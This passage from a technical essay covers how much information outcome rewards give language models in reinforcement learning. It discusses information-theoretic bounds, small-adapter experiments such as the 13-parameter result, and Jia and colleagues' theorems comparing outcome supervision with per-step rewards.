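Ord checks the 3-bit figure against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens. If each parameter stores about 30 bits, the model has room for 3 bits per token. That assumes learned information fills the parameters completely. In experiments with synthetic data, networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave room for 0.2 bits per token. The gap between pretraining and long tasks would still be more than 200,000 to one.

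Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, made a related argument about the success probability in late 2025. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that replies to Ord and Patel, his point is that pretraining must first raise the success rate to a non-trivial level. Suppose the answer is a single token. If 100,000 answers are equally likely, showing the model the right one provides 16.6 bits, while telling it whether one guess is right provides 0.00018 bits on average. If only two answers are possible, both provide the same amount of information. The disadvantage of an outcome reward therefore depends on how many answers are still plausible under the model, and pretraining rules out most of them.

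Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article of September 2025 by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the most careful version of the limit. Let f be the unknown reward function, meaning the rule for which responses earn a reward. The update from one rollout is g = Aψ, where A is the advantage and ψ is again the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. The model and its random draws determine ψ, so ψ carries no information about f, and everything the update reveals about f has to come through the single number A. In symbols,

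$$I(g;f\mid\text{history})\ \le\ I(A;f\mid\psi,\text{history})\ \le\ H(A),$$

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, H is entropy, and the history is everything that happened earlier in training. If A can take B different values, H(A) is at most log<sub>2</sub> B. With group-relative advantages, A also depends on the other rollouts in the group, but eight right-or-wrong results together still carry at most eight bits.

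Schulman uses this to predict that training with outcome rewards should need very little storage, not to object to those rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained by reinforcement learning alone, using 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout could provide at most one bit, for a total of less than 0.7 megabytes.

### How many bits a change needs

A small supply of information is an obstacle only if the model needs to learn more. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely strategies takes about 10 bits. If the model already uses the right strategy in a quarter of its attempts, selecting it takes only 2 bits. In general, selecting something the model does with probability p takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, and 1/p is the value that the coverage coefficient approaches. Even the 20-token answer from the first section, with ten equally likely choices for each token, needs only about 66 bits.

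That answer is unlearnable because each attempt supplies so little information. As p falls, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of bits per attempt shrinks almost in proportion to p. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 1/p attempts, which is the average wait for a success. In the table above, at p = 0.001, a single success provides the 10 bits needed to select the answer, but it takes about a thousand attempts to get one. For a single prompt, then, the information argument adds almost nothing to the complaint that success is rare.

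More information per example helps when a model has to learn many unrelated things. A ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits. A model can get all of them from reading the number once, whereas guessing would take billions of attempts, and learning one number doesn't help with the next. But a habit such as checking a calculation applies to many prompts, so results from all of them help the model learn the same few bits. Ten updates with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt use 5,120 results, which is far too little information to learn a language but can be enough to choose between a few habits.

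*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses this distinction to explain why reinforcement learning works well on language models. It argues that pretraining provides a lot of information, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, while an outcome reward provides little information, but all of it about success. The post calls itself speculative, and "all" is too strong because a result can depend heavily on luck.

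Ord accepts a milder version. He writes that success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task, while much internet text has little value. He expects the shortage of information to limit the range of skills models learn more than how well they learn each one. Pretraining improved models on thousands of topics that nobody had chosen, but he predicts that reinforcement learning will mostly improve the skills developers train directly. If so, outcome rewards could still work very well on the trained tasks.

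### How small the change can be

If training with outcome rewards adds only a little information, a small change to the model should be enough to hold it. Researchers test this with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the adapters have about 3 million trainable numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

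Thinking Machines trained that model on GSM8K and MATH with outcome rewards and found that a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. But on large supervised datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind full training when they ran out of capacity. *Tina* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with adapters and reports results competitive with other reinforcement-learning models built on the same base.

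These results fit the argument but are a weak test of it. The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model could store at least 2 bits per trainable number. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter could store 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the most the rewards could have provided.

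Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran a much tighter test in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used fixed random matrices to spread a handful of trainable numbers across the whole network. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%. Adapters of the same sizes trained to imitate written solutions reached only 83% and 84%, respectively. Training with rewards used about 90,000 results, so the 208-bit change held at most 0.2% of the information those results could have carried.

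Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the adapter has to store under each method. Imitation gives every word of a solution equal weight, so a small adapter wastes capacity on irrelevant details. With an outcome reward, the effects of those details cancel out over many rollouts.

The headline result probably overstates how much reasoning fits into 208 bits. In another comparison, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88% on GSM8K before training, a score they take from a different paper, and training 13 numbers raises it only to 92%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 numbers gave this model 87% of the improvement from training all its weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more to gain, and training 196 numbers gave it only 29% of the improvement, while training 100,352 gave it 80%.

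Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how many bits it takes to store a useful change to a model. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B with outcome rewards, separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using 102,400 rollouts each. They then trained a small adapter to copy each trained model, rounded the adapter's numbers to five levels and compressed them. The compressed adapters took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, and kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they copied.

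The adapters learned from feedback on every token, through on-policy distillation, and did better than adapters of the same kind trained directly on outcome rewards. The experiment therefore shows that a small change is enough for most of the improvement, but not that training on outcome rewards would produce such a compact change. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar copying test, with only 100 problems, to argue that reinforcement learning selects among things the model can already do.

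A small change also has the advantage of leaving little room to memorise the training prompts. If a change takes C bits to describe and there are m training prompts, then with high probability its accuracy on new prompts of the same kind is at most about √(C ln 2 / (2m)) below its training accuracy. For the mathematics adapter of Zhu and colleagues, C is 7,726 and m is 456,285, which gives a bound of about 8 percentage points.

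### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one problem can match training on thousands. One problem can provide more than one bit, since the model samples new rollouts at every update. But the model kept improving on other problems after it had mastered the training problem. By then nearly every rollout succeeded, so the results carried almost no information, and the later gains probably have another source. The paper concludes that the base model already had the reasoning ability and that training on very little data, with encouragement to explore, brought it out.

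Some of these gains may be specific to the base model. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main experiments because Qwen's pretraining data was known to improve its math, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They cite a study suggesting that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, a tiny change to Qwen could raise its score by making it recall what it had seen or answer in the expected format. The 13-number result is therefore weak evidence about models in general. The rank-1 result on Llama doesn't have this weakness, but rank-1 training allows a much larger change to the model.

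### What the sampled text adds

A rollout contains far more information than its reward. If a fifth of the tokens in a 10,000-token solution are 50/50 choices, the text records 2,000 random bits. These bits come from the model's own sampling, so on their own they contain no information about which answers the checker accepts. But they determine which method the reward reinforces. A reward of 1 reinforces induction if the model used induction, and guessing if it guessed.

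This is how a few bits of reward can change a very large number of weights. Wu and colleagues compared published models with the models they were trained from, and found that reinforcement learning left between 47% and 86% of the weights practically unchanged, compared with 2–60% for supervised fine-tuning. Even with 86% unchanged, about a billion weights in a 7-billion-parameter model had changed, far more than the rewards could have specified individually. The sampled text probably determined many details of these changes. Consistent with this, two models trained on mathematics by different teams had changed in nearly orthogonal (unrelated) directions, although differences in data and method may also have contributed.

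Agents see text that they didn't write, such as error messages and file contents, which can carry information that the reward lacks. Schulman's proof treats only the reward function as unknown, so it doesn't limit what a learner could get from such text. An agent can use an error message within the same rollout, but the policy gradient doesn't train it to predict the next one. Schulman notes that other algorithms learn to predict what they observe and could learn much more from each attempt. Ord quotes the technologist Steve Newman's worry that a model learning from month-long projects would get one bit of learning per month. That is true of the final reward, but a month of work also produces a long record of what went wrong.

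### Long attempts with predictable results

The information argument is strongest when each attempt takes many tokens and its result is easy to predict. Dividing the number of tokens in a rollout by h(p) gives the minimum average number of tokens a learner must generate per bit of information from the reward.

| Tokens per rollout | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 or 0.9 | p = 0.01 or 0.99 | p = 0.001 or 0.999 |
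|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,100 | 6,200 | 44,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 21,000 | 124,000 | 880,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million | 2.1 million | 12 million | 88 million |

Whether this takes too much compute depends on the size of the change. Suppose a long task needs a change of 8,000 bits, about as much as the largest adapter of Zhu and colleagues. With a million tokens per rollout and p = 0.5, the minimum is 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Ord's estimate for GPT-4's pretraining. At p = 0.001, it is about 700 billion. Real training is less efficient. The models that Zhu and colleagues compressed had needed 102,400 rollouts, which would be about 100 billion tokens at a million tokens per rollout. Generating a token also takes more compute than reading one, so these totals understate the compute required relative to pretraining.

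There is little direct evidence on how much more computation reinforcement learning needs because it gets so little information per token. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that increasing the computation for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold brings the same gain as increasing the computation for answering 100-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Ord's estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of information per token, since the returns depend on the choice of tasks and the algorithm as well.

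Developers can get more information from each attempt by grading partial success. Ten equally common grades carry 3.3 bits instead of 1. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few. When p is near 0, developers can also use the remedies described earlier, such as easier tasks and partial solutions, which raise both the success rate and the information per attempt.

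Those remedies don't help when p is near 1 and the aim is greater reliability. Ord notes that many practical uses require success rates above 99%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on million-token tasks generates about 100 million tokens for each failure, and at 99.9% it generates about a billion. The agent would fail more often on harder tasks, but those might not be the failures the developer needs to remove.

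## The theorem that outcome supervision is statistically no harder

The limits in the previous section apply to any learner that gets one result per attempt, but they don't show how much a reward at every step would help. Jia and colleagues' main theorem shows that a learner that sees only outcome rewards doesn't need exponentially more examples than one that sees per-step rewards, provided that the examples cover the relevant choices well enough. This comparison is statistical, meaning that it counts examples and ignores the computing time needed to learn from them.

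### Two records of the same attempts

Suppose a fixed policy, π<sub>off</sub>, has produced n recorded attempts at a task with H steps. At each step h, the policy takes an action a<sub>h</sub> in a state s<sub>h</sub> and moves to the next state. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, which for a language model is a rollout. The learner must learn from these attempts and cannot collect more, a setting called offline learning.

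With per-step rewards, each record has the form

$$(s_1,a_1,r_1,\;s_2,a_2,r_2,\;\dots,\;s_H,a_H,r_H),$$

and with an outcome reward it has the form

$$(s_1,a_1,\;s_2,a_2,\;\dots,\;s_H,a_H,\;R),\qquad R=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_H.$$

Both records show every state and action, but the second gives only the total reward instead of the reward at each step. In both cases the learner looks for the policy π with the highest average total reward, J(π). Jia and colleagues assume that the reward at each step depends only on the state and action at that step, and they scale the rewards so that every total lies between 0 and 1.

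Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a choice between options A and B. At each step, one option earns a reward of 0.05 and the other earns nothing. The choices don't affect what comes next, so the state is just the step number. A learner with per-step rewards can identify the better option at a step from one example of either. A learner with outcome rewards gets only the 20 choices and their total reward. If the total is 0.55, it can infer that 11 of the choices were right, but not which ones.

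### How well the data cover a new policy

The learner wants to judge policies that behave differently from π<sub>off</sub>, and a new policy may often do things that are rare in the data. Concentrability measures how bad this mismatch can get. Write d<sup>π</sup>(s, a) for the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a there, and d<sup>π</sup>(τ) for the probability that it produces the whole trajectory τ. The state-action concentrability is

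$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}=\max_h\ \sup_{s_h,\,a_h}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(s_h,a_h)},$$

and the trajectory concentrability is

$$C_{\mathrm{traj}}=\sup_{\tau}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(\tau)}.$$

In the 20-choice task, suppose π<sub>off</sub> picks A or B at random each time and the new policy always picks A. At any single step, the new policy picks A with probability 1 and the data contain A half the time, so C<sub>sa</sub> is 2. The complete sequence of 20 A's has probability 1 under the new policy and 1/2<sup>20</sup> in the data, so C<sub>traj</sub> is 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. C<sub>sa</sub> stays at 2 however long the task is, while C<sub>traj</sub> doubles with every extra choice. C<sub>sa</sub> can never exceed C<sub>traj</sub>, because the probability of a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that pass through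 them.

Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough for both per-step and outcome rewards. With per-step rewards, the smaller ratio is usually the one that matters because the learner can estimate the reward of each state and action separately. Outcome rewards seem to require the larger ratio, because the learner can check its estimated totals only on whole trajectories of the kind that π<sub>off</sub> produces. If they did, and the number of examples had to grow in proportion to the ratio, learning from outcome rewards would take about 500,000 times as many examples as learning from per-step rewards in this small task.

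### Fitting rewards to the totals

Their method turns outcome rewards into estimated per-step rewards. The developer first splits the data in half and chooses a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every state and action. From this set, the developer picks the candidate r̂ whose sums best match the recorded totals in the first half:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2.$$

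The developer then uses r̂ to label every step in the second half of the data with a reward, and runs any offline algorithm that expects per-step rewards.

The 20-choice task shows why this can work with so little data. Even if each option could be worth any amount, only 21 numbers would matter: the total for choosing B every time, and the gain or loss from switching to A at each of the 20 steps. When the totals are exact, 21 suitably varied attempts determine these numbers, and therefore the total for each of the million possible sequences, so the best sequence can be identified even if it isn't in the data.

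The fit cannot recover every individual reward. If r̂ is 0.01 too high for both options at step 1 and 0.01 too low for both at step 2, every total stays the same, so we cannot detect the error from the data. The error is harmless because, with the totals unchanged, every policy keeps its true value.

Theorem 1 limits how far the fitted rewards can misjudge a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

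$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where J<sub>r̂</sub>(π) is the policy's average total according to the fitted rewards, |𝓡| is the number of candidates, and ≲ hides a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many examples. The number of candidates matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. In the 20-choice task there are 2<sup>20</sup> ways to decide which option is better at each step, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 14.

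The theorem bounds the error for one policy at a time, but the offline algorithm has to choose between policies, and it may choose a bad one because r̂ overestimates its value. For example, suppose option B at step 7 occurs in one attempt out of a million. Overestimating its reward barely affects r̂'s fit to the data, but the chosen policy might take B every time. The guarantee for the complete method therefore uses the largest C<sub>sa</sub> of any policy the algorithm might output.

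In an appendix, Jia and colleagues use pessimism to weaken this condition, so that the data only need to cover the best policy. The learner keeps every model of the task that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and judges each policy by the lowest value that any of these models gives it. Policies that the data cover badly therefore tend to get low values.

The theorem supports the claim that outcome supervision is "no harder" because learners with per-step rewards also depend on coverage. In the worst case, they need on the order of C<sub>sa</sub>/ε² examples to come within ε of the best policy. The bound for outcome supervision depends on C<sub>sa</sub> and ε in the same way, but has extra factors of H.

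### Why errors of opposite sign cannot hide

Let f be the error of the fitted rewards, r̂ − r*, where r* is the true reward function, and let f(τ) be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Fitting the totals makes f(τ) small on the data, but the errors at individual steps could still be large. An error of +0.3 early on and −0.3 later would cancel. A new policy that kept the first and avoided the second would then look 0.3 better than it is. The change-of-trajectory-measure lemma, which is the main step in the proof, rules this out for policies that the data cover well:

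$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\ \lesssim\ H^3\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

Suppose a learner can reach a state s by route A or B and leave it by continuation C or D, and the fitted rewards are wrong by +0.3 on A and C and by −0.3 on B and D. If the data contained only A followed by D and B followed by C, the errors would cancel in every total, and the learner would overestimate a policy that takes A and then C by 0.6. But π<sub>off</sub> chooses the continuation based only on s, so it cannot match the continuation to the route. If it uses each route and each continuation half of the time, A is followed by C in a quarter of the attempts and B by D in another quarter. Half of the totals are then wrong by 0.6, so these rewards would not fit the data.

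This argument depends on the Markov property, meaning that once the state is known, what happens next is independent of how the learner got there. Every route into a well-visited state s can therefore be followed by every continuation out of it. If all the totals are exactly right, each route into s must have the same error, c(s), and each continuation must have error −c(s). The error of a single step from s<sub>h</sub> to s<sub>h+1</sub> is then c(s<sub>h+1</sub>) − c(s<sub>h</sub>). Adding these differences along a trajectory leaves only the values at its two ends, which are both zero. The total is therefore correct even for a trajectory that never occurred in the data, as long as each of its steps occurred in some attempt.

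Real fits have small errors, so the full proof uses approximate versions of these statements. A state is good if the errors on nearly all routes into it lie within η of one number and the errors on nearly all continuations lie within η of the negative of that number. Attempts that pass through a bad state often have a large total error, so bad states must be rare in the data. A new policy visits them at most C<sub>sa</sub> times as often as π<sub>off</sub> does, and it could meet one at any of H steps. The risk therefore grows by a factor of about H · C<sub>sa</sub>, rather than multiplying from step to step as the trajectory ratio does.

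If a trajectory contains only good states and the moves between them also pass a similar test, its total error is at most 5Hη. Combining these facts gives

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big(|f(\tau)|\ge\eta\big)\ \le\ 33\,H\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}\ \Pr_{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}\big(|f(\tau)|\ge\tfrac{\eta}{15H}\big).$$

One factor of H in the lemma comes from the number of steps, and the other two come from squaring the 15H.

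We can calculate the worst case exactly for the 20-choice task. Let M be the average total error in the data, and let d<sub>h</sub> be the amount by which the error of option A at step h exceeds the average error at that step. Random choices give a mean squared error of M² + Σd<sub>h</sub>². The policy that always picks A has a squared error of (M + Σd<sub>h</sub>)², which is at most 21 times as large by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A reward model that scored whole sequences without adding up steps could be wrong about only the sequence of 20 A's, which would make the factor 2<sup>20</sup>. A sum of per-step rewards cannot be wrong about only one sequence, because an error about A at one step affects half of all the attempts.

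The original lemma is much looser than this. Its proof gives a constant of 7,425, so the guaranteed factor for the 20-choice task is 7,425 × 20³ × 2, or about 119 million. That is worse than the trajectory ratio, which grows exponentially but doesn't exceed the lemma's factor until the task has 29 steps.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and reduced the dependence on H. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, state the improved version as

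$$\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[f(\tau)]\big)^2\ \le\ H\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\ \mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

Here the guaranteed factor for the 20-choice task is 40, close to the exact answer of 21. Because the left side is now the square of the average error, and Theorem 1 needs only the average, the theorem's factor can drop from H<sup>3/2</sup> to H<sup>1/2</sup>.

### Using advantages or Q-values as per-step rewards

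Jia and colleagues' second result applies when a developer can start new rollouts from the middle of an attempt. Developers commonly evaluate a partial solution by having some policy μ finish it many times and averaging the outcome rewards. These averages estimate the Q-function Q<sup>μ</sup>(s, a), the value V<sup>μ</sup>(s) and their difference, the advantage A<sup>μ</sup>(s, a), which an earlier section defined for single tokens. Developers have used both Q-values and advantages as per-step rewards, but only advantages are safe to use this way.

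When a model writes text without calling any tools, the next state is certain once the model has chosen a token. The advantage of a step is then its reward plus the change in value:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=r_h+V^{\mu}(s_{h+1})-V^{\mu}(s_h).$$

Summing this over a whole response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves R − V<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>1</sub>). If the outcome reward is 0 or 1, V<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>1</sub>) is μ's probability of success on the prompt. This value is the same for every response to the prompt, so the policy that maximizes total advantage also maximizes outcome reward, even if μ is a poor policy. When the next state is partly random, the identity holds on average.

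Jia and colleagues bound how much errors in the estimated advantages can worsen the final policy. The policy falls short of the best one by at most 2H√C times the root-mean-square error of the estimates, plus the shortfall of the algorithm that optimises them. C is again a concentrability, here the largest ratio between any policy's visits and the distribution on which the developer measures the error.

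A Q-function counts future rewards again at every step, which can change the best policy. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the first move leads to b or c and earns nothing. The second move earns 1 or 0 from b, and 2/3 or 1/2 from c. The policy μ goes to b and would take the worse second move from either state. The table shows the two routes, each with the better second move.

| Route | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
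|---|---|---|---|
| b, then 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c, then 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The Q-values add up to more through c, so the learner goes there and loses 1/3 of the maximum reward. The Q-value of the first move includes the 1/2 that μ would earn at c, and the Q-value of the second move counts the reward at c again. The loss can be larger in longer tasks. Suppose that the first of 20 steps leads either to a route that can earn 1, on which μ fails at the last step, or to a route that always ends with 0.06. The Q-values add up to 1 on the good route and to 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 on the poor one, so the learner takes the poor route and loses 94% of the reward it could have earned.

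Q-values can still be useful as feedback. Within a single state, Q<sup>μ</sup> and A<sup>μ</sup> differ by the same amount for every action, so they rank the next steps in the same order. The problem arises when a learner tries to maximise the sum of Q-values across steps.

Correct advantages also don't guarantee that training will find the best policy. In the table, the first move to c has an advantage of 1/2 and the first move to b has 0, which is the same problem that kept GPT-2 from finding the best policy in the toy experiment described earlier.

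### Data, reward class and horizon

Jia and colleagues' guarantee for outcome data assumes that the data already exists. Most reinforcement learning of language models is online, meaning that the model produces new rollouts as it changes, and what it learns now affects what it tries later. An online learner therefore has to create the good coverage that an offline learner can take as given. Jia and colleagues leave the online case to future work. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting rewards first and then exploring based on the fit can fail completely.

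The theorem also assumes that the candidate set 𝓡 contains the true reward function. If it doesn't, the fitting error may never reach zero, however much data there is, and the lemma allows the remaining error to grow when the policy changes. A larger set makes the assumption more likely to hold but increases log |𝓡|. For a reward model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, log |𝓡| is about 11 billion, so the bound would require more than 11 billion attempts before it guaranteed anything. Real reward models learn from far less, so the bound describes how the need for data grows but is little use for estimating how much is needed.

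The theorem also requires the true total to be a sum of rewards that each depend on one state and one action. It therefore doesn't contradict the first section's example, in which an all-or-nothing checker grades a 20-token answer with ten choices for each token. No set of separate rewards for the 20 tokens adds up to that checker's outcome. Ren and Xie prove that this kind of reward, which requires every step to succeed, can require exponentially many examples even when C<sub>sa</sub> is at most 2. If the checker instead gave a twentieth of a point for each correct token, 181 numbers would determine all the totals, and the method would apply with C<sub>sa</sub> = 10.

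The remaining factors of H can be large. Theorem 1 implies a number of examples that grows with H³, and H³ is 125,000 for 50 reasoning steps and a trillion for 10,000 tokens. For the pessimistic version, when the total reward can be as large as H, Jia and colleagues find a gap of H³ between their bound for outcome rewards and the one for per-step rewards. The abstract of their conference paper calls outcome supervision "no more statistically difficult", but this is accurate only with the qualification that another version of the abstract adds, "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

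Ren and Xie narrowed the gap considerably. For rewards of up to 1 per step, they prove that outcome rewards require about H⁴/ε² attempts when coverage is good, and that no algorithm can do better in general. They compare this with a known minimum of H³/ε² for per-step rewards and conclude that outcome supervision requires more attempts by a factor of H. Their hardest case is a chain of two-way choices like the one above. It is hard because the recorded outcome only has to equal the true total on average, so each record can be very noisy. With exact totals, about H + 1 well-chosen attempts would be enough for the same chain.

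### Step-correctness labels contain other information

Neither data set in the theorem contains step-correctness labels, which are what *The Critical Horizon* (2026) means by process supervision.

For example, the earlier AIME solution reached the correct answer because its two errors cancelled. Step-correctness labels would mark both errors, but the per-step rewards must add up to the outcome reward of 1, however they are divided. Even extensive fitting to outcome rewards is not certain to identify the errors, because the final answer was correct.

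Jia and colleagues informally describe process supervision as feedback on the quality of each step, such as whether a step in a model's reasoning is correct. They suggest that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. Their theorem supports this explanation only if the experiment used per-step rewards that add up to the outcome reward. Human labels for the steps contain extra information, so a learner might do better with them even if its algorithm made perfect use of the outcome rewards.

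### When the state is the whole text

The theorem is much less informative under the usual definition of a language model's state, which is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The last state and the last token together contain the entire response. The probability of reaching that state and choosing that token is therefore the probability of the whole trajectory, so C<sub>sa</sub> equals C<sub>traj</sub>.

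Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend their results to preferences, where a person only indicates which of two responses is better. They improve the analysis of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model, but they note that in the token-level setting the state-action ratio "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability". Their improvement matters more in areas such as robotics, where many different histories can lead to the same state.

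C<sub>sa</sub> depends heavily on how the state is described. In the 20-choice task, it rises from 2 to 2<sup>20</sup> if the state records all the earlier choices, although the task and the data are the same. The proof also loses its main tool, comparing different routes into the same state, because each state now has only one route into it. In the example with routes A and B, the two routes would lead to different texts, so data in which A is always followed by D would contain nothing about A followed by C.

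The comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds but can become trivial. When a checker scores an answer only once, at the end, the natural per-step rewards are 0 for every token except the last, which gets the outcome reward. The two data sets then contain the same information. Per-step rewards add information only if a developer has another way to divide the total among the steps, such as estimated advantages.

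For a language model, the strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the size of the trajectory ratio. Suppose the starting model answers correctly with probability p, and the target policy gives the same responses but only the correct ones. The target policy then produces each correct response 1/p times as often, so the ratio is 1/p, and the coverage coefficient approaches the same value. Outcome rewards are then enough to learn from when the model succeeds fairly often. On prompts where success is very rare, which are the ones where people most want denser feedback, the guarantee is weak for both kinds of feedback.

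This favourable ratio applies to one well-chosen target. The simpler guarantee requires coverage of every policy that the algorithm might output, including one that always writes the same long response. If that response contains 2,000 tokens that the starting model each gave a probability of one half, the ratio is at least 2<sup>2,000</sup>. Only the pessimistic version avoids this problem, but it requires searching through all the models that fit the data, which is impractical for a large network.

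A coarser description of the state could restore the advantage of the smaller ratio. For example, many derivations lead to the same equation, and the remaining steps may depend only on that equation. But the proof also requires that the policy that produced the data depended only on the state. A language model's next step can depend on everything it has written so far, including how it reached the equation, so errors in the steps before the equation could again cancel errors in the steps after it.

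Fitting to whole responses can still work well in practice. Yuan and colleagues used this idea in a training method that adjusts the model so that one equation holds for each complete response, rather than one for each token. The method needs only one rollout per prompt and no value network. It scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks.

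## Settings where outcome feedback is provably harder

The offline theorem guarantees a good policy when the recorded attempts already cover good behaviour. Online learners don't start with such data, and developers sometimes want something other than a policy, such as the location of an error or a program that can check solutions. In some of these settings, learning from outcome feedback takes far more data than learning from feedback on single steps.

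### When the learner gathers its own data

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues analyse online learning from outcome rewards. There is no fixed data set to compare a policy with, so they replace concentrability with coverability:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{h,\,\pi}\ \sup_{s,a}\ \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

Here d is the same probability as in concentrability, taken at step h, and μ<sub>h</sub> is any distribution over state-action pairs at that step. Coverability is therefore the concentrability of the best possible data set for the policies under consideration. The best μ<sub>h</sub> weights each state-action pair in proportion to the highest probability that any policy has of reaching it. C<sub>cov</sub> is the sum of these highest probabilities, at the step where the sum is largest. In the 20-choice task, one policy always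 picks A and another always picks B, so C<sub>cov</sub> is 1 + 1 = 2.

Their algorithm relies on optimism. It keeps a set of candidate reward functions and a set of candidate Q-functions. In each round it selects one of each, looking for a pair that fits all past outcomes well and predicts a high total reward, and then acts as the Q-function recommends. Either the prediction is right and the learner has found a good policy, or the outcomes help rule out the pair. Each round consists of H attempts. In the h-th, the learner follows the new policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy after that, so comparing neighbouring attempts indicates what each step adds to the total.

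To come within ε of the best policy, this learner needs on the order of C<sub>cov</sub>H³/ε² attempts, times the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. The known guarantee for GOLF, a similar algorithm that uses per-step rewards, is better by a factor of only about H. When coverability is small, learning from outcome rewards therefore takes only moderately more data online, as it does offline. The theorem assumes that the candidate sets contain the true functions and that another set contains every one-step update of a candidate Q-function.

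The algorithm has to select the two functions together. Chen and colleagues show why with a two-step task in which only the second move affects the reward. The first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for move A and 0.19 for move B, so the best total is 0.40. Suppose the learner also considers a wrong reward function that assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. Both reward functions give B a total of 0.39. A learner that fits the rewards first may settle on the wrong one and take B every time. It then always receives the 0.39 it predicted, so more data never corrects the mistake. The optimistic learner instead picks the true function, which fits the data equally well and predicts a total of 0.40 for A, so it tries A and discovers that A is better.

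A simpler algorithm works when each action determines the next state, as in text written without tools. It needs no separate reward functions and makes one attempt per round. It searches for a Q-function whose changes from step to step add up to the observed outcome. This avoids the nested optimisation that makes the general algorithm hard to run, but the bound in its guarantee grows with H⁴ instead of H³.

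Neither guarantee is of much use for a language model whose state is the whole text. The theorems cover policies that always take the action with the highest predicted value, so each policy always writes the same response to a given prompt. With a single prompt, C<sub>cov</sub> is then the number of different responses the candidate policies could write. For the 20-token answer with ten choices per token, that number can be 10<sup>20</sup>, which makes the bound no better than trying every answer.

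### Step rewards that cancel

Chen and colleagues also construct a task in which learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from per-step rewards, even though the task has only two steps and the learner knows how its moves change the state. Each per-step reward is a generalised linear function, meaning that it depends only on the inner product of the learner's choice with an unknown vector of d numbers.

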